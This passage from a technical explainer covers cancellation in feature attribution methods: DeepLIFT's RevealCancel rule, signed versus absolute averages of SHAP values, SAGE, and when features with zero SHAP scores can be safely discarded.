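This zero belongs to two of the three categories. The function is flat in i₁ as long as i₁ is larger, so integrated gradients has no positive or negative slopes to add along the line. Inside the network, however, the flatness comes from two routes with slopes of +1 and −1 that cancel. A network could also compute the minimum as i₂ − max(0, i₂ − i₁). For the same inputs, its hidden unit is off, so the only route from i₁ contributes nothing and i₁ scores zero without any cancellation. The cause of a zero can therefore depend on how a network is wired, even if the function and the score are the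 same.

### The RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues' solution, the RevealCancel rule, treats positive and negative changes separately at each hidden unit. In the example, it works as follows:

1. Split the change in the unit's input into a positive part, +5 from i₁, and a negative part, −3 from i₂.
2. Measure the effect of each part on the unit's output when it comes first and when it comes after the other part.
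3. Average the two effects of each part.
4. Pass these averages on to the output in place of the Rescale contributions.

| Part | Effect if it comes first | Effect if it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, +5 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3.5 |
| Negative, −3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 − 5 = −3 | −1.5 |

The averages add up to 2, the change in the unit's output. The network subtracts this output, so i₁ scores 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and i₂ scores +1.5. In general, each input receives ½ min(i₁, i₂), which is also its baseline Shapley value. The rule gives the same result for the alternative wiring.

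The averages are Shapley values for a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part, so the calculation takes little compute however many inputs the unit has. Inputs that push the unit in the same direction share their part's score in proportion to their contributions. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), RevealCancel differs from Rescale in how it treats interactions between the positive and negative groups. RevealCancel first divides these interactions equally between the two groups.

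RevealCancel doesn't prevent every cancellation, because it still adds signed contributions from different paths through the network. For example, with inputs of 0 or 1, a network that computes x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs increase the hidden unit's input, so there is no negative part to separate. The unit's output rises by 1, and each input gets half of that. The network subtracts twice the unit's output, so this path contributes −1 for each input, which cancels the direct contribution of +1. Both inputs score zero under RevealCancel, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values, although setting just one of them to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1.

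### Tests of the rule and its problem with noise

Shrikumar and colleagues tested RevealCancel on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters, with inserted short patterns that bind two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether both patterns were present, which resembles the minimum because neither pattern is enough alone. In sequences with both, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, but RevealCancel never did.

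They also tried to turn one handwritten digit into another by erasing up to 20% of the image's pixels, using the scores to choose which ones. RevealCancel outperformed the other backpropagation methods, and replacing it with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. This is weaker evidence about cancellation than the DNA test, because a ranking of pixels can improve for many reasons.

As its designers point out, RevealCancel can give credit to noise. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, z − 2), and its input z rises from 0 to 1 through a positive part of +3 and a negative part of −2. The unit stays off, so Rescale gives both parts a score of zero. RevealCancel assigns +½ to the positive part and −½ to the negative part, because the unit would have switched on without the negative part. These scores are useful if the negative part is a real signal that holds the unit back, but they are noise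 if inputs below the threshold are only noise.

In the DNA test, the cleanest scores came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers, which look for short patterns, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, which combines those patterns. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that when a pattern detector stays inactive, its input may well be noise. This mix of rules became the software's default for genomics.

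Keeping positive and negative contributions separate throughout a network creates a different problem. DeepLIFT lets them mix between layers. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) tested a variant that kept them completely separate and found that, as its scores passed back through the layers, they converged towards a pattern that hardly depends on the later layers. Such scores can't explain much about a particular output.

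### Separating signs in current software and research

Most DeepLIFT software leaves out RevealCancel. According to kundajelab, the popular implementations override a network's gradient calculations, which makes the rule hard to implement. One of them, DeepSHAP, matches the Rescale rule on networks made of linear layers and ReLUs. For the minimum network with a single baseline of zero, it would therefore give one input a score of 0 and the other a score of 3, although the exact Shapley values are 1.5 each. *DeepLift* in Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, also supports only Rescale, with RevealCancel promised for later releases. The R package in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) offers both rules.

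In Captum, the scores can depend on how a programmer writes the minimum. The source code has a separate rule for PyTorch's built-in minimum of two varying inputs. This rule averages each input's effect with and without the other, so inputs of 5 and 3 score 1.5 each. If the programmer writes the same function with a ReLU, Captum applies Rescale, and the inputs score 0 and 3.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) changes DeepLIFT's baseline but keeps the Rescale rule. Sarpong and Commey list RevealCancel as a remedy for a case that integrated gradients doesn't handle, but they don't test it.

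In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), Liu, Ganguli and colleagues split integrated gradients into one score for each route from an input to the output, then total the positive and negative scores separately. Their toy model computes d = a + b − ab. With a baseline of zero, the direct route from a contributes a and the route through the product contributes −ab/2. When b = 2, these cancel and the overall score for a is zero, but the separate totals are a and −a.

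In a network of ReLUs, the slope of a single route is either zero or the product of its weights, so the slope can't change sign between the baseline and the input. Scoring each route separately therefore removes cancellation both along the line from baseline to input and between routes. The scores still depend on how the network is wired. For the minimum of 5 and 3, one network has two routes from i₁ that score +5 and −5, and the other has a single route that scores 0.

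Liu and colleagues used this method to find out why a neuron in a digit classifier was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for that digit. They found that strong positive and negative contributions cancelled across the 16,384 routes from the neuron to the output. The positive and negative totals were about as large as in cases where the neuron had a big net effect on a digit's score. Some neurons further along these routes had small totals because large contributions cancelled, and others because every contribution was weak. The neuron was chosen because it was often active and its contributions to the correct digit's score were large on average, ignoring their signs, but only weakly correlated with its activity. A single neuron selected in this way doesn't show how common such cancellation is. Liu and colleagues also found partial cancellation between routes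 in a model of the mouse retina, and other researchers have found opposing routes in language models.

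## How does averaging over inputs change which features rank as important?

Ranking features for a whole data set requires combining each feature's scores on many inputs into a single number. Averaging the scores with their signs can rank a feature last even if it strongly raises some predictions and strongly lowers others. Dropping the signs before averaging prevents this, but different ways of dropping them can produce different rankings.

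### Four ways to summarise a feature's scores

Write φᵢ(x⁽ʲ⁾) for the attribution of feature i on the j-th of n inputs. Four possible summaries are:

- Signed mean: (1/n) Σⱼ φᵢ(x⁽ʲ⁾)
- Mean absolute attribution: (1/n) Σⱼ |φᵢ(x⁽ʲ⁾)|
- Root mean square: √((1/n) Σⱼ φᵢ(x⁽ʲ⁾)²)
- Maximum: the largest |φᵢ(x⁽ʲ⁾)| over all inputs

The root mean square gives large scores extra weight, and the maximum ignores everything except the largest one.

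In an example model, f = 4A + B + 10C, all three features have a baseline of zero. In the data, A is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest, B is always 1, and C is 1 on 5% of the inputs and 0 elsewhere. The model has no interactions, so Shapley values and integrated gradients both score each feature by its own term (4A for A, for example).

| Feature | Scores | Signed mean | Mean absolute | Root mean square | Maximum |
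|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 on half, −4 on half | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | +1 on all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | +10 on 5%, 0 elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.24 | 10 |
| Ranking | | B, C, A | A, B, C | A, C, B | C, A, B |

Ranking features by their signed mean attribution puts A last, although changing A from −1 to +1 raises the output by 8. A's cancellation ratio across inputs is 1, meaning its positive and negative attributions cancel completely. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds an absolute-value version of its scores because signed scores may cancel across data points.

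The other three summaries differ mainly in where they rank C, which has no effect on most predictions and a very large effect on a few. The mean absolute attribution is useful for finding which features affect predictions most overall. The maximum is better for finding rare but large effects, though a single faulty record can determine it.

### Why the signed mean of SHAP values is zero

With SHAP, analysts often explain the same data they use as the background. The signed mean is then zero for every feature, not just features like A, regardless of the model.

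Completeness is part of the explanation. The SHAP values for an input add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], which averages to zero over the background data, so the signed means of all features must sum to zero. Completeness alone would still allow some of these means to be positive and others negative.

To see why each one is zero, average the value function over the explained inputs and call the result V(S). Under the observational form, averaging v(S) over the known features' values gives the overall expected output:

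V(S) = E[ E[f(X) | Xₛ] ] = E[f(X)]

V is the same for every set S, so adding a feature never changes it, and every marginal contribution averages to zero over inputs. The Shapley value is a weighted average of marginal contributions, so its mean is also zero. If the features are independent, the interventional form equals the observational one, so the same argument applies.

If the features are dependent, V(S) can differ between sets under the interventional form, but the signed means are still zero. Here

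V(S) = E[ f(Xₛ, X′ᵣ) ]

where X is the explained input, X′ is an independently drawn background row, and R contains all the features outside S. Both come from the same data, so swapping them leaves the expectation unchanged, and V(S) = V(R). Every set has the same averaged value as its complement.

Now let T be the set of all features that are neither in S nor equal to i. The complement of T ∪ {i} is S, and the complement of T is S ∪ {i}. Therefore

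V(T ∪ {i}) − V(T) = V(S) − V(S ∪ {i})

The averaged contribution of feature i to T is the negative of its averaged contribution to S. S and T also have the same Shapley weight, because the weight is the same for sets of size |S| and d − |S| − 1. All the contributions therefore cancel in pairs.

In the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ from Hiabu and colleagues, a feature's contributions cancel when averaged over correlated inputs. For ρ = 0.3, V averages 0.6 when no feature is known, 0 when only one is known and 0.6 when both are. On average, x₁ therefore contributes −0.6 if it is added first and +0.6 if it is added second, so its average SHAP value is 0. The formula for its SHAP value, x₁ + x₁x₂ − ρ, gives the same result because x₁ averages to 0 and x₁x₂ averages to ρ.

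In the model with A, B and C, changing the baseline from zero to the data mean leaves A's scores at ±4. B's score drops to 0 because B never varies, and C now scores +9.5 on 5% of the inputs and −0.5 on the rest. All three signed means are zero. The mean absolute attributions are 4 for A, 0 for B and 0.95 for C, so C now ranks above B only because the baseline changed.

In practice, signed means may not be exactly zero, because the explained inputs and the background are often different samples. If both samples come from the same population, any nonzero mean is sampling error, and ranking features by signed mean would order them by that error.

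*InstaSHAP* suggests checking a feature's global importance through the variance of its Shapley values over the data. Its example is f = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), where x₁ scores zero at x₁ = ¼ but not at most other values. When the signed mean is zero, this variance equals the square of the root mean square. With a fixed baseline, the two can differ. B always scores 1, so its root mean square is 1 but its variance is 0, and ranking by variance would miss it.

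### When a signed mean is informative

A signed mean can be informative if the baseline is fixed, because the scores for each input then add up to the prediction minus the output at that baseline. In the first table, the signed means sum to 1.5, which is the average output minus the baseline output of 0.

Nelson (2026), in *Beyond Attention*, explained a model that classifies samples of gut bacteria as coming from healthy people or people with inflammatory bowel disease, using a fixed baseline in which every species has zero abundance. A positive score means that a species' observed abundance pushes the model towards disease, and a negative score means it pushes towards health. Because zero abundance means the same thing in every sample, a species' average score shows the typical direction of its effect. However, a species that pushes towards disease in some samples and towards health in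 others would still average close to zero. For species with ambiguous effects, Nelson recommends Integrated Hessians, a second-order method that measures how one feature changes the model's sensitivity to another.

Signed means need not vanish when we average over a subgroup and keep the whole data set as background. They then add up to the group's average prediction minus the overall average. In the example, A has a signed mean of +4 among inputs with A = 1 and −4 among the rest. If we instead use the group's own data as background, the zero-mean result applies within the group and the signed means vanish again. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* recalculates Shapley values within each region of the data, but it plots them against the feature's value with a fitted curve, so the direction remains visible.

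The zero-mean result also does not hold when the explained output depends on the correct answer. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) averages the Shapley values for the probability that a classifier gives to each input's true label. The background rows have no connection to that label, so swapping them with the explained inputs changes the average. The signed means add up to the model's accuracy on the real inputs minus its accuracy when it receives randomly drawn inputs instead, where accuracy is how often a label drawn from the model's predicted probabilities is correct.

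### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies and the other features keep their observed values. Positive and negative effects can cancel in this average, so the plot can hide an influential feature, just as a signed mean can. Hiabu and colleagues show that the plot for a single feature equals that feature's main effect plus a constant. A flat plot therefore means that the feature has no main effect, but it may still interact with other features.

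Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, demonstrate this with 1,000 simulated observations of

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂·1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise

where each feature ranges evenly from −1 to 1, and 1(X₃ ≥ 0) is 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The slope in X₂ is +5 for half of the observations and −5 for the other half. A boosted tree model fitted to these data has an almost flat partial dependence plot for X₂.

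To fix this, they draw one curve for each observation, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. It shows how the prediction for that observation would change if X₂ varied and the other features stayed fixed. The partial dependence plot is the average of these curves. In the example, the individual curves are close to straight lines, some rising and some falling.

For this function without the noise, mean absolute SHAP values show the influence of X₂ and X₃, which the partial dependence plots miss. The main effects of X₂ and X₃ are both zero, and their interaction is 5X₂ or −5X₂, depending on the sign of X₃. SHAP splits this interaction equally between them, so each has a mean absolute value of 1.25, compared with 0.1 for X₁. Ranking features by the slopes of their partial dependence plots would instead put X₁ first, because only its plot has a slope.

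Goldstein and colleagues found a similar, less extreme pattern in a random forest that predicts median house prices in areas of Boston. The partial dependence plot for the age of the homes was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline, but the individual curves showed the predicted price rising with age in some areas and falling in others. It tended to rise where homes had more rooms than the median and fall where they had fewer. These changes, measured from the prediction at the lowest age, reached about 14% of the range of prices. The curves were nearly flat below an age value of about 60, so most of the cancellation occurred above it.

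### How the choice of summary changed rankings in two trained models

Even summaries that prevent cancellation across inputs can rank a real model's features differently. *Summarize with Caution*, by Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, compared four such summaries on SHAP values from two models. One model predicted whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, using the Adult data set from the 1994 US census. The other predicted a person's risk of death, using data from NHANES, a long-running health study.

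The first summary was the mean absolute value, the default in the SHAP software. The second was the range, the highest score minus the lowest. The third, the typical range, was the 95th percentile minus the 5th, which leaves out extreme scores. The fourth was the share of people for whom a feature's absolute score was among the three largest. Okeson and colleagues didn't include the signed mean, so their study shows how much the rankings depend on the summary even when scores of opposite sign can't cancel.

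| Model | Feature | What the summaries showed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Capital loss | Eighth by mean absolute value, second by range |
| Income | Capital gain | Third by mean absolute value (0.73), but in the top three for only 20% of people |
| Income | Hours worked per week | Lower mean absolute value (0.43), but in the top three for 34% of people |
| Risk of death | White blood cell count | High by both range and typical range |
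| Risk of death | Red blood cell count | High by range, but not by typical range |

Like feature C in the earlier table, capital loss and capital gain have large effects on a minority of people. Okeson and colleagues attribute the high range of capital loss to a few extreme values in the data. A developer would need to check whether these values were errors or real losses. The contrast between the two blood cell counts suggests that the white cell count matters for a sizeable group, while the red cell count's range may come from outliers.

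The range can also make an influential feature look irrelevant. A feature that adds the same amount to every prediction relative to a fixed baseline, as B does, has a range of zero.

Okeson and colleagues then examined whether the extra rankings affected developers' conclusions. In preliminary interviews, all ten developers had said they used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. Seven returned for the main study, where they first saw a notebook with the default ranking and plots of the individual scores, then a second notebook that added the other three rankings. Most became less certain about what the model had learned. Five looked into features on which the rankings disagreed, and one of them concluded that outliers had pushed capital gain into the top three by mean absolute value. Another noticed a group of patients with implausibly low blood pressure, below 20, which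 suggested missing or mistyped data.

The plots in the first notebook already showed the full distribution of scores, but the developers were overconfident because they hadn't paid enough attention to it. However, everyone saw the default ranking first, so some of the change could have come from spending more time with the model. Several developers also doubted they would have time to compare four rankings in their own work.

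### Token scores from embedding coordinates

In language models there is often a further sum, which comes before any averaging over inputs. A token, which is a word or part of a word, enters the model as an embedding, a long list of numbers. Gradient methods score each of these coordinates separately, so the token's own score has to combine them. If eⱼ is the contribution of coordinate j, the main options are:

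- Signed sum: Σⱼ eⱼ
- L1 norm: Σⱼ |eⱼ|
- L2 norm: √(Σⱼ eⱼ²)

If two coordinates contribute +3 and −3, their signed sum is 0, their L1 norm is 6 and their L2 norm is about 4.2. The signed sum preserves completeness and direction, while the norms preserve size.

There has never been one standard way to combine a gradient's coordinates into a single score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists earlier studies that used the L1 norm, the L2 norm or the plain mean, and others that took the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is a signed sum. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks both a gradient norm and the dot product on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. These two scores treat signs differently, but the dot product also takes account of the embedding's actual values, whereas the norm measures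 only how sensitive the output is to the embedding.

Another weakness of a norm of coordinate contributions is that it depends on the coordinate system. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and the embedding differs from its baseline by (1, −1). The contributions are +1 and −1, so their sum is 0 and their L2 norm is 1.41. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and adjust the network's first layer to match, the model computes the same function. The gradient becomes (1.41, 0) and the difference becomes (0, −1.41), so both contributions and their norm are 0. The signed sum is 0 in both coordinate systems. In the rotated coordinates, the change that produced +1 and −1 lies along an axis where the slope is zero.

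The L2 norm of the gradient itself doesn't have this problem. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove that such a norm measures the largest effect a small change of fixed length in the token's embedding could have. Two of their norm-based scores outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set. But these scores also explain a different target, such as the model's confidence or its whole distribution over next words, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of using a norm.

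*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of summary to explain how uncertain two language models were about their answers to medical exam questions. The method averages integrated gradients over several baselines. It ranks each token by the L2 norm of its contributions and checks completeness with the signed sum over all tokens.

Achara and colleagues compared calculations with different numbers of samples in four synthetic test cases. The rankings hardly changed, with median correlations between 0.98 and 1.00 for three kinds of baseline. However, the median gap between the signed sums and the difference they were supposed to explain was 0.014 to 0.64, on a scale where uncertainty runs from 0 to 1. All of these gaps exceeded the tolerance of 0.01. A ranking by norm can therefore be stable even when the scores are inaccurate. Passing the completeness check isn't sufficient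 either, they note, because errors in individual contributions can cancel in the sum.

Achara and colleagues also set the embedding of the highest-ranked token to zero in 100 exam questions per model. This changed the uncertainty more than zeroing random tokens did, by 0.038 in one model and 0.045 in the other. Ranking by the norm therefore finds tokens that affect the model's uncertainty. They didn't test a ranking by signed sums, so their results don't show which summary is better.

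### The costs of absolute averaging

The most obvious drawback of dropping the signs is that the direction of each effect is lost. In the first table, the mean absolute attributions add up to 5.5, although the average output is only 1.5 above the baseline. Some studies therefore report a second number. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection, calculates both the mean absolute attribution of each word, which shows how strongly the word affects the prediction, and the signed mean, which shows whether it tends to support a prediction of dementia.

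Signed mean SHAP values are zero over the background data, but a correlation can be used instead. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports the mean absolute SHAP value together with the correlation between a feature's SHAP values and the feature itself. For A, this correlation is 1, since its score is always four times its value. But correlations can also cancel. In Goldstein's example, the correlation for X₂ is zero because its SHAP value rises with X₂ in half of the data and falls in the other half. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that a feature can be important without having a stable direction. It uses mean absolute SHAP values only to select features and fits a separate statistical model to describe their effects.

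Noise also inflates absolute averages. SHAP values are often estimated from random samples, and positive and negative errors cancel in a signed mean but not in a mean absolute attribution. As *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out, the absolute value of a normally distributed estimate follows a folded normal distribution, in which negative values are flipped to positive. If a feature's true score is zero on every input and its estimates have a standard deviation of σ, its mean absolute attribution is about 0.8σ. With σ = 0.7 this is 0.56, enough to rank the feature above C at 0.5. Using more samples for each input lowers this value by reducing σ, but averaging over more inputs leaves its expected value at 0.56.

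Finally, averaging absolute SHAP values cannot recover effects that have already cancelled within an input. If x₁ and x₂ in Hiabu's function are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance one, the SHAP value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂, and its mean absolute value is about 0.93. The main effect, x₁, and the interaction share, x₁x₂, have mean absolute values of 0.80 and 0.64, for a total of about 1.43, so about 35% of the total cancels before the averaging. Hiabu and colleagues propose taking the absolute value of each main effect and interaction share before adding them, which would give 1.43. This loss matters especially to people who use aggregate SHAP values to discard features, a practice Bhattacharjee and colleagues examine.

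### Scores based on prediction error

Some global scores measure how much a feature improves predictions instead of how much it changes them. One of these is SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced in 2020. Its value function is the reduction in average loss, or prediction error, when the model knows the features in S:

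v(S) = E[loss of the average prediction] − E[loss of the prediction from S]

SAGE values are the Shapley values of this function. Covert and colleagues show that they also equal the average of SHAP values calculated for the loss on each input. On a single input, the SHAP value is positive if the feature brings the prediction closer to the truth and negative if it pushes the prediction further away. SAGE averages these values with their signs, so a feature's positive values on some inputs can cancel its negative values on others.

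Suppose a model's only feature, x₁, is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model outputs x₁. The true outcome equals x₁ on 75% of the inputs and −x₁ on the other 25%. Without the feature, the model predicts its average output, 0, and its squared error is always 1. With the feature, the error falls to 0 on 75% of the inputs and rises to 4 on the rest, so the average change in error is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0. The SAGE value of x₁ is therefore zero, although x₁ determines every prediction and has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.

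This value is zero because the model relies on x₁ too heavily. The best prediction from x₁ is ½x₁, which would give improvements of +0.75 and −1.25 and a SAGE value of 0.25. Covert and colleagues prove that SAGE values are never negative for an optimal model if the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities. For an optimal model with cross-entropy loss, each SAGE value is the average information that the feature adds to different sets of other features. The amount added is never negative, so the value is zero only if the feature adds no information to any set.

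Models that aren't optimal have no such guarantee. Covert and colleagues trained a model on data from a bank's marketing calls and then changed how the test data encoded one feature. When they supplied the length of the call in seconds instead of minutes, the cross-entropy loss rose from 0.204 to 0.870, compared with 0.361 for predicting the base rate for everyone. The SAGE value of call length went from positive to strongly negative. Increasing the month by one raised the loss only to 0.300, but it also sharply lowered the month's SAGE value. Between the correct encoding and a badly corrupted one, there can be a level of corruption at which a feature's benefits and harms are equal, and its SAGE value would then be zero.

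## Can a feature be discarded if its score is zero on every data point?

A feature can't, in general, be discarded because its score is zero on every data point. Its interventional SHAP value can be exactly zero at all of them even when the model's output changes with the feature from one data point to another. Its mean absolute attribution is then also zero.

Scientists often use mean absolute SHAP values to decide which features deserve attention. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (Conference on Learning Theory, 2025) list ten recent examples. A study of wastewater treatment picked the top four of 32 features, a study of physiological age picked the top 20 of 48, and a study of alcohol misuse called a feature significant if it scored at least twice the average. Papers often mention that low-scoring features could be dropped, but scientists are careful about actually dropping them. That caution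 is reasonable, because selecting features by mean absolute SHAP value and a chosen threshold generally comes without formal statistical guarantees (Zheng and Raskutti, *MinShap*, 2026). Bhattacharjee and colleagues worked out when the practice is sound.

### A function on a ring

In one counterexample, the data have two features and all lie on a ring in the plane. The function varies with both features on the ring, but the SHAP value of x₁ is zero at every point on the ring.

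This is possible because SHAP values also depend on the function's outputs off the ring. The interventional value function can combine x₁ from one point on the ring with x₂ from another, and the combination can land in the hole or outside the ring, where no data point ever lies. One can therefore choose the function's outputs there to offset the effect of x₁ on the ring.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found suitable outputs with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. A linear program works here because every SHAP value is a weighted sum of the function's outputs. They divided the plane into a grid with one output per cell, required the SHAP value of x₁ to be zero in every cell on the ring, and maximised the difference in output between two cells with the same x₂ and different x₁. The same method gave counterexamples on a 3 × 3 grid with data in four cells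 and on a 4 × 4 grid with data in eight.

### The same effect with three data points

An example with only three data points is small enough to check by hand. Let the data be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), all equally common, and let the function have these outputs:

| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

The first two data points differ only in x₁, and their outputs are 1 and −1, so one can't discard x₁ over the data.

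At (0, 0), the value function is as follows:

- With no feature known, it is the average output over the data, (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0.
- With only x₁ known, x₂ is 0 in two thirds of the draws and 1 in the rest, which gives ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · (−5) = −1.
- With only x₂ known, x₁ is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, which gives (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0.
- With both known, it is 1.

So x₁ contributes −1 if it comes first and +1 if it comes second, and its SHAP value is zero. At (1, 0) the signs are reversed, and at (2, 1) x₁ contributes zero in either order. x₂ gets all the credit, scoring 1 at the first data point and −1 at the second even though its value is the same in both.

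The outputs −5 and 5 cause this, and neither belongs to a data point. If we replace them with 1 and −1, the function no longer depends on x₂. Its outputs on all three data points stay the same, but x₁ now scores 1, −1 and 0. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention that Slack and colleagues used such off-data outputs in 2020 to make an unfair model look fair.

### Checking every combination of values

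The solution is to look at the SHAP values over the whole extended support, not just on the data. The extended support is the set of all combinations in which each feature ranges independently over its own values. For the ring, this is the enclosing square, and for the three data points, it is all six cells of the table.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support exactly when the feature can be discarded there. The data lie inside the extended support, so the feature can then be discarded over the data as well. In the three-point example, x₁ scores −3 at (0, 1) and +3 at (1, 1), which reveals that the function depends on x₁. When they required scores of zero on the whole grid instead of just the ring, the linear program could no longer find a function that depends on x₁.

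One direction of the proof is easy: if the feature never changes the output, every marginal contribution is zero. The other direction goes roughly like this:

1. Split the SHAP value into A − B, where A is the weighted average of the value function over sets that include the feature and B is the average over sets that leave it out.
2. B never uses the feature's actual value. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, then A = B, so A doesn't depend on the feature either.
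3. A contains the function f itself with a weight of 1/d, from the set of all features. The other terms in A are averages of f, and an algebraic argument shows that they can never cancel f out. Two different functions therefore always have different A's.
4. A function that ignores the feature has an A that ignores it. On a finite grid, steps 3 and 4 together imply that an A that ignores the feature can only come from a function that ignores it, so f must be such a function.

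The argument fails if the scores are zero only at the data points, because A and B then agree only there and the outputs can vary elsewhere.

A shorter argument works if the background data also contain all combinations and the features are independent. With two features, the score of x₁ is then m₁ + ½m₁₂, its main effect plus half the interaction, and m₁₂ averages to zero over x₂ for any fixed x₁. If the score is zero everywhere, averaging it over x₂ gives m₁ = 0, so m₁₂ is zero too. With more features, repeating this step shows that the pairwise interactions involving x₁ are zero, then the three-way interactions, and so on.

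The cancellation is hidden in the three data points because they don't include x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, where the effects don't cancel. When x₁ = 0, the main effect is −1. The interaction share is +1 at x₂ = 0, which cancels the main effect, and −2 at x₂ = 1, which brings the total to −3.

### Shuffling the columns

Scores in a real data set are rarely exactly zero, and a feature with a few large scores can still have a small average. Suppose each of the three missing combinations in the example occurs in one row out of a thousand, and the original three remain equally common. The data now cover the whole extended support, so the scores of x₁ can't all be zero. But its mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.008, compared with 0.67 for x₂.

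Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore compute the average over the extended distribution, which draws each feature independently from its own distribution. In practice this takes three steps:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table separately, so that each feature keeps its values but loses its connection to the others.
2. Compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, with the shuffled rows also serving as the background.
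3. Average the absolute scores of each feature.

The SHAP software needs no changes. Suppose the original example has 900 rows, 300 for each data point. The table shows the expected number of rows after shuffling and the SHAP values of x₁ computed with those rows as background data.

| Combination (x₁, x₂) | Rows before | Rows after | Output | SHAP value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 300 | 200 | 1 | 0 |
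| (1, 0) | 300 | 200 | −1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 100 | −5 | −3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 100 | 5 | +3 |
| (2, 1) | 300 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The mean absolute SHAP value of x₁ is 0 before shuffling and 600/900 ≈ 0.67 afterwards. The score of x₂ rises from 0.67 to 0.89.

Shuffling needs enough rows to work. If the data set had only the three original rows, one shuffle in three would pair the values as before, and x₁ would still score zero.

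### How small is small enough?

For small scores, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a bound. Let f be a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and let ε be a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the extended distribution. Then there is a function g that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

E[(f − g)²] ≤ d²ε

where the expectation is also over the extended distribution.

The factor d² appears because each feature gets only 1/d of an interaction among all d features, so an effect can be d times as large as the score it produces. When the features are independent, main effects and interactions are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up rather than cancel.

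The bound is often too loose to be useful. For any f between 0 and 1, the constant ½ is off by at most ½, so its mean squared error is at most 0.25. The bound improves on this only if ε is below 1/(4d²), which is 0.0025 for 10 features and about 0.0001 for 48. In the shuffled example, rescaling the outputs to lie between 0 and 1 gives x₁ a score of 0.067 and a bound of 0.27. The best function without x₁ always outputs 0.5, and its actual error is 0.06.

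An intermediate step of the proof gives a tighter bound, which uses the mean of the squared scores instead of the mean of their absolute values. In the example, the mean squared score is 0.02, so the bound is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08.

Over the extended support, an analyst who drops several features at once can add up their bounds. If the analyst can discard each of two features separately, they can also discard both together. Adding bounds isn't safe over the original data. In the earlier example from Raskutti and colleagues, f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ and the two features are always equal in the data, so the analyst can discard either feature but not both.

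### KernelSHAP and sampling error

Exact SHAP values require the value function for all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features, so most people use an approximation. The most popular is KernelSHAP, which samples subsets and fits a linear regression to the value function. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's mean absolute KernelSHAP score on the shuffled data is ε, some function that doesn't use the feature has a mean squared error of at most d²(ε + η). The η term covers the gap between the computed average and the value it approaches as the sample grows.

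This result doesn't depend on how well KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values, because the scores it converges to are weighted combinations of the value function with the properties the proof needs. An analyst doesn't know η, but earlier work by Covert and Lee found that KernelSHAP converges quickly in practice.

In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) deal with sampling error differently, by deriving confidence intervals for the mean absolute SHAP value. They define SHAP values for the true average outcome at each input, not for a particular model's predictions, and assume that mixing features from different rows gives only combinations that the data could contain. The ring violates this assumption, so a narrow interval around zero wouldn't make it safe to discard x₁ there.

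### Limits of the guarantee

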